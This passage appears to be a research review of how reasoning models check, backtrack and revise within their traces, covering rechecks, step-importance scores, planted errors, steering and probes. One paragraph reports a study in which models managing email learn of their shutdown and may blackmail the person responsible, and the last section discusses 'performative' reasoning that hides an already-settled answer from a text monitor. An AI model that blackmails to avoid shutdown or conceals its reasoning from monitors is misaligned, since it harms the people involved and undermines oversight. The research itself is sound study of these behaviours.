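In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied checks throughout the trace by having GPT-5 label the steps in traces from four open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. In many cases, about a third or more of the steps commented on the model's own reasoning. They divided these steps into "rethinks", which change the approach, and "rechecks", which test an intermediate result. In Qwen3-8B's traces, rechecks made up 40 to 58% of these steps. About 85 to 95% of the rechecks found nothing wrong.

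The other 5 to 15% did find an error, which adds up when a trace contains many checks. At a rate of one correction per ten checks, a model that makes 20 checks would fix two mistakes per trace. The share also varies with the material. When Long and colleagues had GPT-5 label rechecks from another set of competition problems, about 30% of the rechecks they kept had corrected something.

To see how much the rechecks mattered, researchers used a small classifier to detect when a model was about to begin one. They then inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking and that the model would go on to the next step. After a weaker sentence, such as "No need to check", models often started the check anyway.

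| Model | Normal accuracy | All detected rechecks suppressed | Only those judged unnecessary suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 81.0% | 79.6% | 81.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66.7% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.9% | 81.2% | 83.5% |

Suppressing all detected rechecks shortened the traces by 11 to 13% and lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Rechecks of intermediate results therefore seem to help, but less than one might expect given how many there are. A model that skips a recheck may still catch the mistake later, for example when it tries another method.

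For the last column of the table, the software looked up the 30 earlier rechecks most similar to each new one, from a collection of 10,000. It suppressed the new recheck only if more than 80% of those 30 had been unnecessary. This shortened the traces by 8 to 9% with little change in accuracy. The small improvements for two of the models may be due to chance, because results on the individual sets moved by up to 4 points in either direction.

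A model's probabilities also partly indicate which checks are unnecessary. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, examined passages that merely affirm what the model has already written, usually after correct steps. When they sampled several continuations from the point where such a passage began, the model sometimes reflected and sometimes continued the solution. The first word of these passages, often "wait", had a lower probability on average than the first word of other reflective passages.

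Liu, Shen and colleagues used this difference to shorten traces by preventing the model from writing "wait" whenever the word's probability was below a chosen threshold. Across five open-weight models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this cut the length by 8.4 to 18.7%, while average accuracy changed by less than 1 point. They tried five thresholds on each model and report these savings for a threshold of 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the model, so someone who has to choose a threshold in advance may save somewhat less. The models could still begin a check with another word, which may be why they still made necessary checks.

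Han and colleagues tried to remove excess checking through training instead. Within one output, their models write an answer and a verdict on it, then revise the answer only if the verdict is negative. The training rewards successful corrections and penalises changing a right answer to a wrong one. Three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters scored about 1 point higher on average with this training than with the best alternative training method. Their outputs were up to 50% shorter than with other ways of reasoning.

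### Changes of approach and lower accuracy

Reconsidering can also mean dropping a whole line of reasoning before any answer appears. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) searched more than a million traces for these changes, which they call shifts. A shift requires both a phrase such as "wait" or "hold on" and a real change, for instance to another method or a different candidate answer. GPT-4o was used to label whether a trace contained a shift, with "no" as the label in doubtful cases.

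The traces came from Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and from Llama 3.1 8B, at many points during reinforcement learning. The smallest model worked on MATH-500, cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a puzzle in which the player slides cars out of the way. The other two worked only on MATH-500.

Shifts occurred in 6.31% of all traces and did not become more common during training. For the smallest model, traces with a shift were right 2.57% of the time, compared with 16.44% for the others. But these totals depend heavily on Rush Hour, which the model solved in fewer than 1 in 4,000 attempts. About 70% of all the shifts came from that puzzle, so they could hardly have led to right answers. The results for MATH-500 are more useful:

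| Model | Traces with a shift | Right without a shift | Right with a shift | Gap on the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% | 8.3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% | 8.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% | 5.3 points |

The last column is an estimate from a statistical model that compares attempts at the same problem. This estimate is much smaller than the overall gap, by more than three-quarters for Qwen2.5 7B, so much of the gap arises because models change their approach more often on hard problems.

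The remaining gap does not prove that shifts cause failure either. When a model attempts the same problem several times, it has more reason to change course in the attempts that are going badly. A shift could improve the chances of such an attempt and still leave them lower than those of an attempt that went well from the start. To measure the effect of a shift, researchers would have to stop traces just before one and compare continuations with and without it. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro did not do this, so their description of shifts as symptoms of unstable reasoning is plausible, but their comparison does not establish it.

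The result was different for crossword clues, which solvers often have to reinterpret. Traces with a shift were right about 20% of the time, compared with about 10% for traces without one. But after adjustment for the clue, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

The setup also limited answers to mathematics problems to 750 tokens, so a model that abandoned its approach after 500 may not have had enough left to finish another. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 used more than 9,000 tokens per problem in Li and colleagues' comparison.

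d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro also tested DeepSeek-R1 itself. In their detailed results for MATH-500, about 5% of its traces contained a shift, although their main text gives a rate of at most 0.25%. Traces without a shift were right only 53 to 56% of the time. Kang and colleagues measured 98.4% for DeepSeek-R1-0528 on the same problems, so something in the setup, perhaps the length limit, seems to have held the model back.

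In another experiment, the researchers took a completed answer and asked the model again, adding a sentence such as "Wait, we need to reconsider." For Qwen2.5 1.5B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose 8.41 points, from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second attempt corrected about 50,600 wrong answers but made 23,500 right ones wrong. Accuracy rose 5.97 points for Qwen2.5 7B but fell 4.19 points for Llama 3.1 8B.

The second pass is a new request with a new length limit, not revision within one output. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro compare it only with the first pass, so the gain includes whatever a second attempt would have achieved without the added sentence. The gain is therefore weak evidence that a "wait" in the middle of a trace would help.

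The smallest model benefited most from a second pass when it had been uncertain in the first, meaning that it had spread its probabilities over many possible next tokens. The same measure of uncertainty did not clearly predict success for Qwen2.5 7B, and for Llama 3.1 8B greater uncertainty went with less success. Asking for a second pass only in uncertain cases therefore seems reasonable for the smallest model but not for the two larger ones.

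### Open-ended tasks

Mathematics problems have one right answer, which a model can sometimes check by calculating it another way. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, gave eight models the more open task of supplying four questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a psychological test in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. The models' questions could not be copies or slight variations of existing test questions. In one version of the task the models invented questions, and in the other they looked for suitable trick questions that already existed.

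The models included OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, 23% of the questions met the requirements at first and 44% after reflection. When a second attempt failed, it failed in the same way as the first in 85% of cases, for example by copying an existing question again. Chance alone would have produced about 75%, because a few kinds of failure were so common.

The reflection did not take place within one output, because the researchers sent each model three separate requests: one for the questions, one for an analysis of those that had failed, and one for replacements. The model was also told which questions had failed, so it did not have to detect its own mistakes. Since it replaced only those questions, it could not replace a good question with a worse one. The rise from 23 to 44% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would do if it had to decide for itself what to revise.

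Much of the improvement may have come just from trying again. Asking the models for replacements without any analysis worked about as well as two of the three kinds of written advice they gave themselves. Models marketed for their reasoning ability gained no more than the others.

A check can repeat the mistake it is supposed to catch. In one example, the model o4-mini chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that double in area every day. Its output included the rule that the question must not come from the existing test, but wrongly stated that the riddle met this rule. On its second attempt, it repeated both the rule and the false statement, and chose the same riddle.

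Guo and colleagues' study of rebus puzzles is a closer test of revision within one trace on a task without a fixed method, and it uses more recent models. These models, too, often identified a conflict with their answer without revising the answer effectively. In those traces the model had already found a problem, whereas for most of the checks in the mathematics studies there was no problem to find.

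## Which written steps the answer depends on

Researchers have to interfere with the trace to find out which written steps the answer depends on, because counting how often a model changes its answer doesn't show this. They can alter or delete a step and see whether the answer changes, or compare rollouts from just before the step with rollouts from just after it.

Altering a step shows whether the model uses that text when the rest of the trace is already written, while resampling shows whether writing the step changed what came after it. A step can matter a lot by one measure and hardly at all by the other.

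### The True-Thinking Score

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, altered traces one sentence at a time. They used forced answering, cutting the trace right after the sentence and adding "The final result is" to make the model answer at once. They recorded the probability of the answer that the model gives with its full trace, then changed the numbers in the sentence by 1 to 3 and measured the probability again. If a sentence had no numbers, they deleted it instead.

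They made this comparison under two conditions. In the first, all the earlier steps stay as the model wrote them, and the difference in probability measures how necessary the step is. In the second, the numbers in the earlier steps are altered too, and the difference measures how far the step is sufficient to produce the answer with little support from the rest. The True-Thinking Score (TTS) is half the sum of the two effects, regardless of their direction:

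TTS = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Suppose the probability of the answer is 0.95 with the step intact and 0.94 with it altered, so necessity is 0.01. When the earlier steps are altered, the probability is 0.40 with the step intact and 0.10 with it altered, so sufficiency is 0.30. The score is the average of the two, ½ × (0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. A score based on necessity alone would be 0.01, which would make the step look almost irrelevant to the answer.

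Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if altering it hardly affects the answer. Their main counts use a threshold of 0.005, at which the two effects add up to at most one percentage point. On MATH, a large set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B fell below this threshold, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of these steps were calculations, but some were self-checks. In a problem about an octagon, for example, every sentence of one self-check scored below 0.005. The model had found a side length of about 4.142 inches, wrote "Wait, but let me compute" the value more accurately, and arrived at 4.14 again.

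Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model needs its low-scoring steps by deleting the lowest-scoring half from traces by Nemotron3-Super-120B and having it answer from the rest. Accuracy stayed close to its original level, but it fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps instead. The model can therefore answer from a shortened trace, but it might not have been able to write the remaining steps without first writing the deleted ones.

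A training experiment comes closer to testing that. After training on 300 shortened traces, Nemotron3-Nano-30B still solved 88% of a sample of MATH problems, and its average trace shrank by one-third, from 732 to 488 tokens. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a 66% reduction, but 488 is two-thirds of 732.

They also tested whether steering can make a model use a step it would otherwise ignore. They computed the average difference between the activations at steps with very high scores and at steps with a score of zero, and added it to the activations at a chosen step. One test used cases where DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B had answered correctly despite a false step. Steering at the most effective layer led the model to a wrong answer in 55% of these cases, compared with 4% for a random direction. The effect was much weaker in a Llama model of similar size, at 17.6% compared with 3.5%.

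In the cases most relevant to self-checking, a model wrote a correct check but still followed an earlier mistake. Steering the activations at the check corrected at best about 51% of these answers. The text therefore often contained the information needed for a right answer, but the model did not use it.

### What a low score can mean

The threshold of 0.005 is a choice, since the score has no natural boundary between steps that matter and steps that don't. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03, and 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3. Zhao and colleagues found that a steering direction computed from steps with scores below 0.03 had almost no effect. They take this as evidence that the model treats such steps much like steps that score zero. If so, the 0.005 threshold undercounts decorative steps. But steps can have similar average activations and still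 differ in how the model uses them.

A low score can also have causes other than an unused step, such as redundancy. If a trace contains the same result three times, a model can ignore an alteration to one copy and use the others. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) describes this problem in experiments that changed or removed single steps and left the rest intact. Even without an important step, the model could often recover the right answer from other steps. Zhao and colleagues' second condition reduces the problem because it also alters the earlier copies, but it can't help if the model can work out the answer directly from the question.

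Another cause is that a model may ignore a false step but use a true one. Suppose a trace for 17 × 24 contains the line 17 × 4 = 68, and a researcher changes 68 to 66. If the model detects the error, it will still answer 408, and the step will appear not to affect the answer. But the model may well have used the 68 from that line in the original trace.

Forced answering also understates the importance of early steps. A decision to convert a number to another base can determine the whole solution, but a model that has to answer before doing the conversion is unlikely to be right with or without the sentence stating that decision. A late sentence that only repeats the result can get a high score, because the model can copy the result from it when the researchers have altered everything else. This may partly explain why Zhao and colleagues found higher average scores for later steps.

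The share of decorative steps also depends on how much redundancy the task allows. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave small Qwen3 models invented facts about invented names and asked questions that required two to six lookups, each starting from the result of the one before. In 88.2% of cases, replacing the name in one of Qwen3-4B's written steps changed the final answer to the one that followed from the new name.

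Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane then left the text alone and replaced the activations at the name with those from a run in which the model had written the other name. This changed the answer as predicted in 76.9% of cases. They conclude that editing the text overstates how much the model depends on a step. But they replaced activations only from a certain layer upwards, so later tokens could still pick up the original name from the layers below. Some of the gap between the two tests may come from this weaker intervention. Most of the steps mattered by either measure, whereas Zhao and colleagues found the opposite for some models on MATH. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B depended less on its steps. In the activation test, its answer changed as predicted in 68% of cases with two lookups and 30% with six.

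### Planting an error and letting the model continue

Jia and Mu let a model respond in writing to an altered step, which forced answering doesn't allow. They took correct solutions of at least three steps that the model had written, altered one step about a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish. The model can continue with the right reasoning as if the error weren't there (silent bypass), point out the error and fix it (explicit correction), or follow it to a wrong answer (error propagation).

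The problems came from GSM8K (grade-school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many school and university subjects), and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). The table shows how often the error led to a wrong answer.

| Model | GSM8K | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B-IT | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

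Gemma's normal accuracy on the three sets was 86.5%, 74.8% and 57.9%, so errors spread more on the sets where its accuracy was lower. Jia and Mu conclude that written steps mostly don't affect the answer on easy problems and start to determine it as a model approaches the limit of its ability. This makes sense, because a model that can do a step without writing it down doesn't need the written version. The best evidence comes from within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of alteration were the same throughout. Errors led to wrong answers in 7.5% of cases in high-school psychology and 53.7% in global facts.

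The three sets are harder to compare because the kind of error differed. Jia and Mu changed numbers or operators on GSM8K but inserted false statements on the other two, such as a confident claim that a wrong option was correct. They therefore also tried false statements on GSM8K, which led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of cases, and changed numbers in a multi-step arithmetic task from BIG-Bench Hard, which led to wrong answers in 64.5%. So difficulty clearly matters, but the kind of error can also matter a great deal, since false statements in that same arithmetic task had led to wrong answers in only 18.6% of cases.

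How often models corrected the error in writing is much less certain, because it depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Error propagation was the same under all four wordings of those instructions, but it had to be, because the judge re-examined only continuations that had not gone wrong. Two human annotators agreed most with the judge under the wording that gave the highest share of silent cases, 89%, which suggests that Gemma usually recovered without mentioning the error.

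The annotators also found mistakes in the propagation figures for BIG-Bench Hard, where automatic scoring had marked some right answers as wrong. In a random sample, they put the propagation rate at 24%, compared with 44% under the original labels. That was still higher than their rates for MMLU (15%) and GSM8K (0%).

The low figures for the DeepSeek model fit other evidence that reasoning models recover well from planted errors. However, Jia and Mu altered steps in the solution the model writes after its trace, so if the trace was still in the context, the model could have taken the right value from it.

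Models may also be more likely to take an inserted step into account if it is worded as a reconsideration. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted steps that restated the options of a multiple-choice question with their letters shifted by one. A consistent model should either reject the new letters and keep its conclusion, or accept them and shift its conclusion too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, QwQ-32B did one or the other in 40% of cases when the step read like ordinary reasoning, and in 69% when it was phrased as a change of mind. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the figure rose from 46% to 63%.

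### Recovering from a longer false start

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, tested larger disturbances than a single wrong number. They started traces with whole passages of useless reasoning and let models continue. Each passage rambled without content, dealt with an unrelated question, answered a slightly different version of the question, or answered the right question incorrectly. The main tests gave problems in mathematics, science and programming to five models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs.

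When asked directly, most of these models could tell that a passage was empty or about another question, and the larger ones were nearly perfect at recognising unrelated passages. But when the same passages came at the start of their own traces, the models did not reliably abandon them, and accuracy fell by up to 92% of its original value.

Larger models did worse than smaller ones after a short unrelated opening, the first tenth of a trace for another question. The smallest model's accuracy was 1.3 times that of the largest. Yang and colleagues read 30 of the 70-billion-parameter model's failures and found that in 28 it had carried on with the unrelated problem. In 29 of the 30, the trace contained at least one moment of reconsideration, but the model re-examined only details of the reasoning it was already pursuing, not whether it was answering the right question. A reader who only counted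 these moments would have missed this error and concluded that the model was checking its work.

Adding "But wait, let me think again" to the end of the inserted passage raised accuracy by 15 to 34 percentage points when the passage was incorrect or was a complete answer to a slightly different question, and by 2 to 13 points in the other cases. After those first two kinds of passage, the models still reached at most about half of their normal accuracy. An instruction in the prompt to look for mistakes made almost no difference.

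These results don't necessarily contradict Gemma's ability to ignore a false step, because the interventions differ in scale. Gemma still had the question and the correct steps before the error, while Yang and colleagues' models started from a passage that could contain a complete wrong solution. The models would also rarely write such an opening themselves, especially one about an unrelated question. The experiment therefore shows how strongly earlier text can keep a model on the same line of reasoning, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

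### Comparing rollouts before and after a sentence

Resampling avoids planted text because the model writes every alternative itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Anchors* to look for sentences with an unusually large influence on the rest of a trace. They chose ten MATH problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence, they sampled 100 rollouts that started before it and 100 that started after it.

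A rollout that starts before a sentence often begins with a sentence that means the same thing, and then it reveals little about what would happen without it. Bogdan and colleagues therefore kept only rollouts that began with something different in meaning. If *p* is the distribution of final answers in those rollouts and *q* is the distribution when the sentence is present, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ:

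importance = Σ *p*(answer) × ln[*p*(answer) / *q*(answer)]

Suppose 40% of rollouts end on 19 and 60% on 20 without the sentence, and 90% end on 19 and 10% on 20 with it. The sentence's importance is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75. If the sentence didn't change the shares, its importance would be 0.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that each of the five digits takes four binary digits, which gives 20. But the first 6 is 110 in binary, with no leading zero, so the right answer is 19. In the rollouts, the chance of a right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model started to convert the number to decimal. Forced answering misses the importance of sentence 13 because the model has only chosen a method by then and can't yet give the result.

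Across the 20 traces, planning sentences and sentences in a category that covers doubt and backtracking had high importance, while calculations had less. With forced answering, calculations ranked highest. Both results can be right, because a calculation may supply the number the model needs even when an earlier decision has made it nearly certain that the model will do that calculation.

Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's internals in two ways. One was to study attention heads, the components that let a token draw on earlier tokens. Some heads, which the researchers call receiver heads, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, mostly those in which the model plans, expresses doubt or checks its work. Switching off 512 receiver heads, about a quarter of all the heads, lowered accuracy on a set of MATH problems from 64% to 28%. Switching off 512 other heads from the same layers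 lowered it to 37%.

The last method hid one sentence at a time from all later tokens and measured how much the model's predictions changed. In the base-16 problem, this linked the sentence in which the model decided to recheck its 20 to the later one in which it noticed the conflict with 19, and to the explanation about leading zeros. The results of both internal methods correlated only weakly with those of resampling, at about 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

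### Why backtracking can matter when many checks do not

Bogdan and colleagues separate backtracking, such as "Wait, I made a mistake earlier," from self-checking, such as a recalculation that ends with "Correct." In their data, self-checking sentences had lower importance than planning and backtracking sentences, which is consistent with the finding that many self-checks are decorative. A sentence that changes the direction of a trace naturally has more effect on the answer than one that confirms it.

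The analysis also leaves out the part of the trace where confirmations are most common, because it covers only the sentences before the point where more than 98% of rollouts end on the same answer. The model solved the chosen problems only some of the time, so its answer could still differ between rollouts.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, measured how much text comes after the answer has settled. They forced gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-14B and a Gemma 4 model to answer after every sentence, and looked for the sentence that increased the model's confidence the most. In gpt-oss-20b's traces on MATH-500, that increase was typically 4.6 times the next largest. It came 43 to 68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the problem set, and as early as 13 to 23% for the Gemma model. The text after it often contained expressions of doubt and further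 checks.

To compare the two parts of a trace, the researchers altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's work on AIME 2025. When they altered 20% of the numbers after the jump, the model gave its original answer in 95% of runs. When they altered 20% of the numbers up to the jump and removed the rest of the trace, it did so in 61%. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because a model with a damaged ending still has an intact beginning to work from. The text after the jump did have some effect, since altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers.

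Scalena and colleagues conclude that later steps have little or no influence on the answer. But their method partly guarantees this result. If a late check overturned a wrong answer, confidence in the final answer would jump there, and the method would count that check as the turning point. So the checks after the turning point are mostly ones that found nothing to correct. Before the turning point, the models often assigned high confidence to a different answer and then switched.

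Resampling can understate the role of a check too, because the model may make the same check later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by repeatedly removing a sentence's content until it no longer came back. They define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds its content survives. Their main test put four open-weight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1-0528, in a fictional scenario where the model manages a company's email, learns that it will be shut down, and may blackmail the person responsible.

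When Macar and colleagues removed a sentence only once, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. When they counted only rollouts in which the content never returned, plans stood out as important, while statements about self-preservation had almost no effect. The result for plans follows partly from the method, since a model that blackmails someone will usually have written a plan to do so, and discarding every rollout with such a plan therefore discards most of the blackmail. For self-checks in mathematics, the method could in principle distinguish a check that the answer doesn't depend on from one that the model would make later if it were removed, but Macar and colleagues did not report that comparison.

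They also found that in the blackmail scenario, sentences the model had written at that point changed its behaviour more than sentences written by a person or taken from another trace. Experiments with planted text may therefore understate how much a model's own doubts affect it. The pattern was less clear in mathematics, where handwritten sentences had no visible effect on the next few lines in 9% of cases, compared with 32% for the model's own sentences.

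### From the trace to the final answer

Even if a step determines how the trace ends, the model still has to write its final answer, often with an explanation. Xiong and colleagues tested whether this answer follows the trace by giving finished traces a new ending. Some endings only asserted that another option was correct, while others gave a plausible argument for it, written by GPT-4o-mini. The model then answered either with an explanation, as it normally would, or immediately. The table shows how often it gave the answer from the new ending on GPQA Diamond.

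| Model | Bare assertion, normal answer | Bare assertion, immediate answer | Plausible argument, normal answer | Plausible argument, immediate answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 23.1% | 76.8% | 19.7% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.4% | 40.5% | 42.8% | 62.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 17.3% | 11.7% | 21.5% | 27.7% |

Xiong and colleagues describe this as a frequent failure to follow the trace, though they acknowledge that it can make answers more accurate. But a model that ignores a bare assertion at the end may be following the rest of the trace, since the assertion contradicts everything before it. When the ending is unaltered, the answer rarely conflicts with it, as Kang and colleagues' experiment with shortened traces showed.

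The larger models followed a plausible argument more often than a bare assertion, which suggests that their answers depended on the content of the ending and not just on the last option mentioned. Reinforcement learning may make a model less likely to follow an altered ending. Skywork-OR1-32B is a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B with further reinforcement learning. On average, it gave the altered answer in 30% of cases on GPQA Diamond, compared with 41% for the original model. On factual questions from MMLU, the figures were 50% and 82%.

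The explanation after the trace can also change the answer. On GPQA Diamond, the answer DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B gave normally, with an explanation, matched the one it gave immediately after the trace in only 67% of cases. For QwQ-32B, the figure was 84%. These traces contained a planted contradiction for the models to resolve. When a trace ends with a contradiction unresolved, the step that decides the answer may therefore come afterward, in text that looks like a summary of the trace.

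## What happens inside the model while it checks and revises

Changing the text of a trace can show which passages the answer depends on, but not how a model detects a mistake or why it writes "wait" at a particular point. To find out, researchers read the model's activations and switch off parts of the network. They have come closest to a full explanation for a small model that makes only one kind of check.

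### Comparing a result with a target

Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with the method used for R1-Zero. After training, the model's traces all followed the same format, in which it tried one combination after another and wrote a verdict after each. To make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, for example, it wrote "(not 28)" after each of four attempts and "(this works)" after 40 × 14 / 20. The researchers could therefore examine the activations just before the model wrote "this" or "not".

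The prompt contains the target number, so the model can check an attempt by comparing its result with that number. Lee, Sun and colleagues looked for attention heads that might do this. Of the model's 576 heads, 33 directed at least 10% of their attention to the target when the model had just written a correct result. These heads, mostly in the first half of the network, activate components in later layers that make words such as "success" and "correctly" more likely.

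The researchers then took 300 problems that the model had solved and switched off the 33 heads whenever the model was about to give a verdict. It almost always rejected its correct solution and kept trying other combinations. Switching off three of the heads had nearly the same effect. When they switched off some of the later components instead, the model became less certain but still wrote "this". Other small sets of heads could also disable the check, so the three heads are an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

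The mechanism seems to predate the reinforcement learning. When Lee, Sun and colleagues showed the base model examples of the format, switching off the 33 heads also disabled its checks, but switching off the three heads had a weaker effect. Training may have concentrated an existing ability in fewer heads.

The check was much harder to disable in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a general reasoning model. The researchers had to switch off 351 of its 1,920 attention heads, and even then the model usually recovered, evidently because it had other ways of reaching the right verdict. For example, it first marked a correct solution as wrong, then wrote "Wait, 68 - 11 + 5 is 62 so that works."

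Countdown answers are also unusually easy to check because the problem states the target number. The heads help the model compare its result with that target, which would probably not reveal a miscalculation that happened to match it. Most problems don't state the answer in advance, so the model has to check its work by recalculating or relying on general knowledge. Lee, Sun and colleagues only speculate that these checks use similar mechanisms.

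### Directions that make a model backtrack

In Countdown, a rejected attempt simply leads to the next one, but in other traces a model may drop a whole approach. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, looked for a direction in the activations that controls this. They had models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs work on 500 tasks, and GPT-4o marked the passages in which the models backtracked. The steering vector is the difference between two averages:

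*u* = mean activation in backtracking passages − mean activation in all traces

The average for backtracking includes the token just before each passage, where the model may already be changing course. Subtracting the overall average removes what all the text has in common. On 50 new tasks, adding *u* to the activations increased backtracking in three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and subtracting it reduced backtracking. The experiment measured only the amount of backtracking, so the additional backtracking may not have been useful.

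A similar direction already exists in a model without reasoning training. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave the same traces to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and its base model, Llama 3.1 8B, and computed a direction from each. Steering worked best when the direction was computed from activations 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking, usually around the start of the previous sentence. Steering the reasoning model with the base model's direction made it write "wait" and "hmm" about as often as steering it with its own. But neither direction made the base model backtrack.

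Ward and colleagues conclude that a direction in the base model's activations already represents something relevant, and that reasoning training connects it to backtracking. They do not know what the direction represents, but it is probably more abstract than a preference for the word "wait", because it doesn't directly raise that word's probability.

Backtracking may be related to uncertainty. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a direction that changes a model's stated confidence. Steering with it also changed the probability of backtracking, about as much as steering with a direction computed from examples of backtracking. Steering that began at a candidate answer in the middle of a trace could remove about four later candidates or add nearly five, with little loss of accuracy. This suggests that most of the added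 or removed backtracking only confirmed an existing answer. In the study's three 32-billion-parameter models, about 87% of rollouts contained only one distinct answer, although the models proposed an answer about eight times per rollout on average.

Other influences on "wait" have little to do with the problem itself. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) traced what led a reasoning model to favour "Wait" just after it had correctly found that two number bases add up to 70. Features that promote words of hesitation contributed most. Features that respond to the prompt's formatting also contributed, as did earlier words of hesitation in the trace, perhaps because the model was continuing a pattern. The analysis did not identify a signal that something was wrong, but the hesitation features seemed to draw mainly on the base model's representations, which could include such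 a signal.

Phan and colleagues looked for a direction related to noticing errors. They compared activations from final answers where the model had silently recovered from a planted error with activations from ordinary correct answers. The resulting direction translates into words such as "Wait" and "however" in the 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, and "wrongly" and "Nope" in Qwen3-4B. Adding the direction made models better at finding mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. It may play only a small part in ordinary traces, because it was derived from planted errors and silent recovery is rare without them.

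### What training adds to a base model

If base models already contain such directions, reasoning training may mainly teach models when to use them. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025). They had a base model write text while a reasoning model derived from it processed the same text. Whenever the two models predicted different next tokens, software identified what kind of step the reasoning model was taking and steered the base model with the direction for that kind of step, chosen from a set of 5 to 15.

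For four models trained by zero-RL, this closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model while steering only 5 to 12% of tokens. For four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces, it closed about 11%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use abilities it already has, whereas imitation adds new ones. Similarly, Kou and colleagues found that models usually picked up the word "wait" by imitating traces, not through zero-RL.

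The 76% probably overstates what the base models could do alone, because the reasoning model guided them at every token and the researchers had trained the directions to reproduce that model's choices. The directions also cover many kinds of reasoning, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from checking or backtracking.

### When a probe can predict the answer before the text reveals it

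Steering shows how researchers can make a model reconsider, but not whether the model is undecided when it does so unprompted. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana and colleagues examined this in DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They compared three ways of predicting a model's final answer from part of its trace:

- a probe that reads the activations up to that point
- forced answering, which makes the model choose an option immediately
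- a text monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the trace so far and reports which answer the model has settled on, if any

Each method had to predict the answer the model would give, whether or not that answer was correct. A probe that read a single token performed barely better than chance, so Boppana and colleagues used one that learns which earlier tokens to rely on. They trained it on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, and also tested it on the much harder GPQA Diamond.

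On MMLU-Redux, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. On GPQA Diamond, all three started near chance and improved gradually. Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model continues as if it were still working out an answer that its activations already reveal.

Their *performativity rate* compares how fast the accuracy of two methods rises over the trace:

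rate = |slope of the probe's accuracy − slope of the monitor's accuracy|

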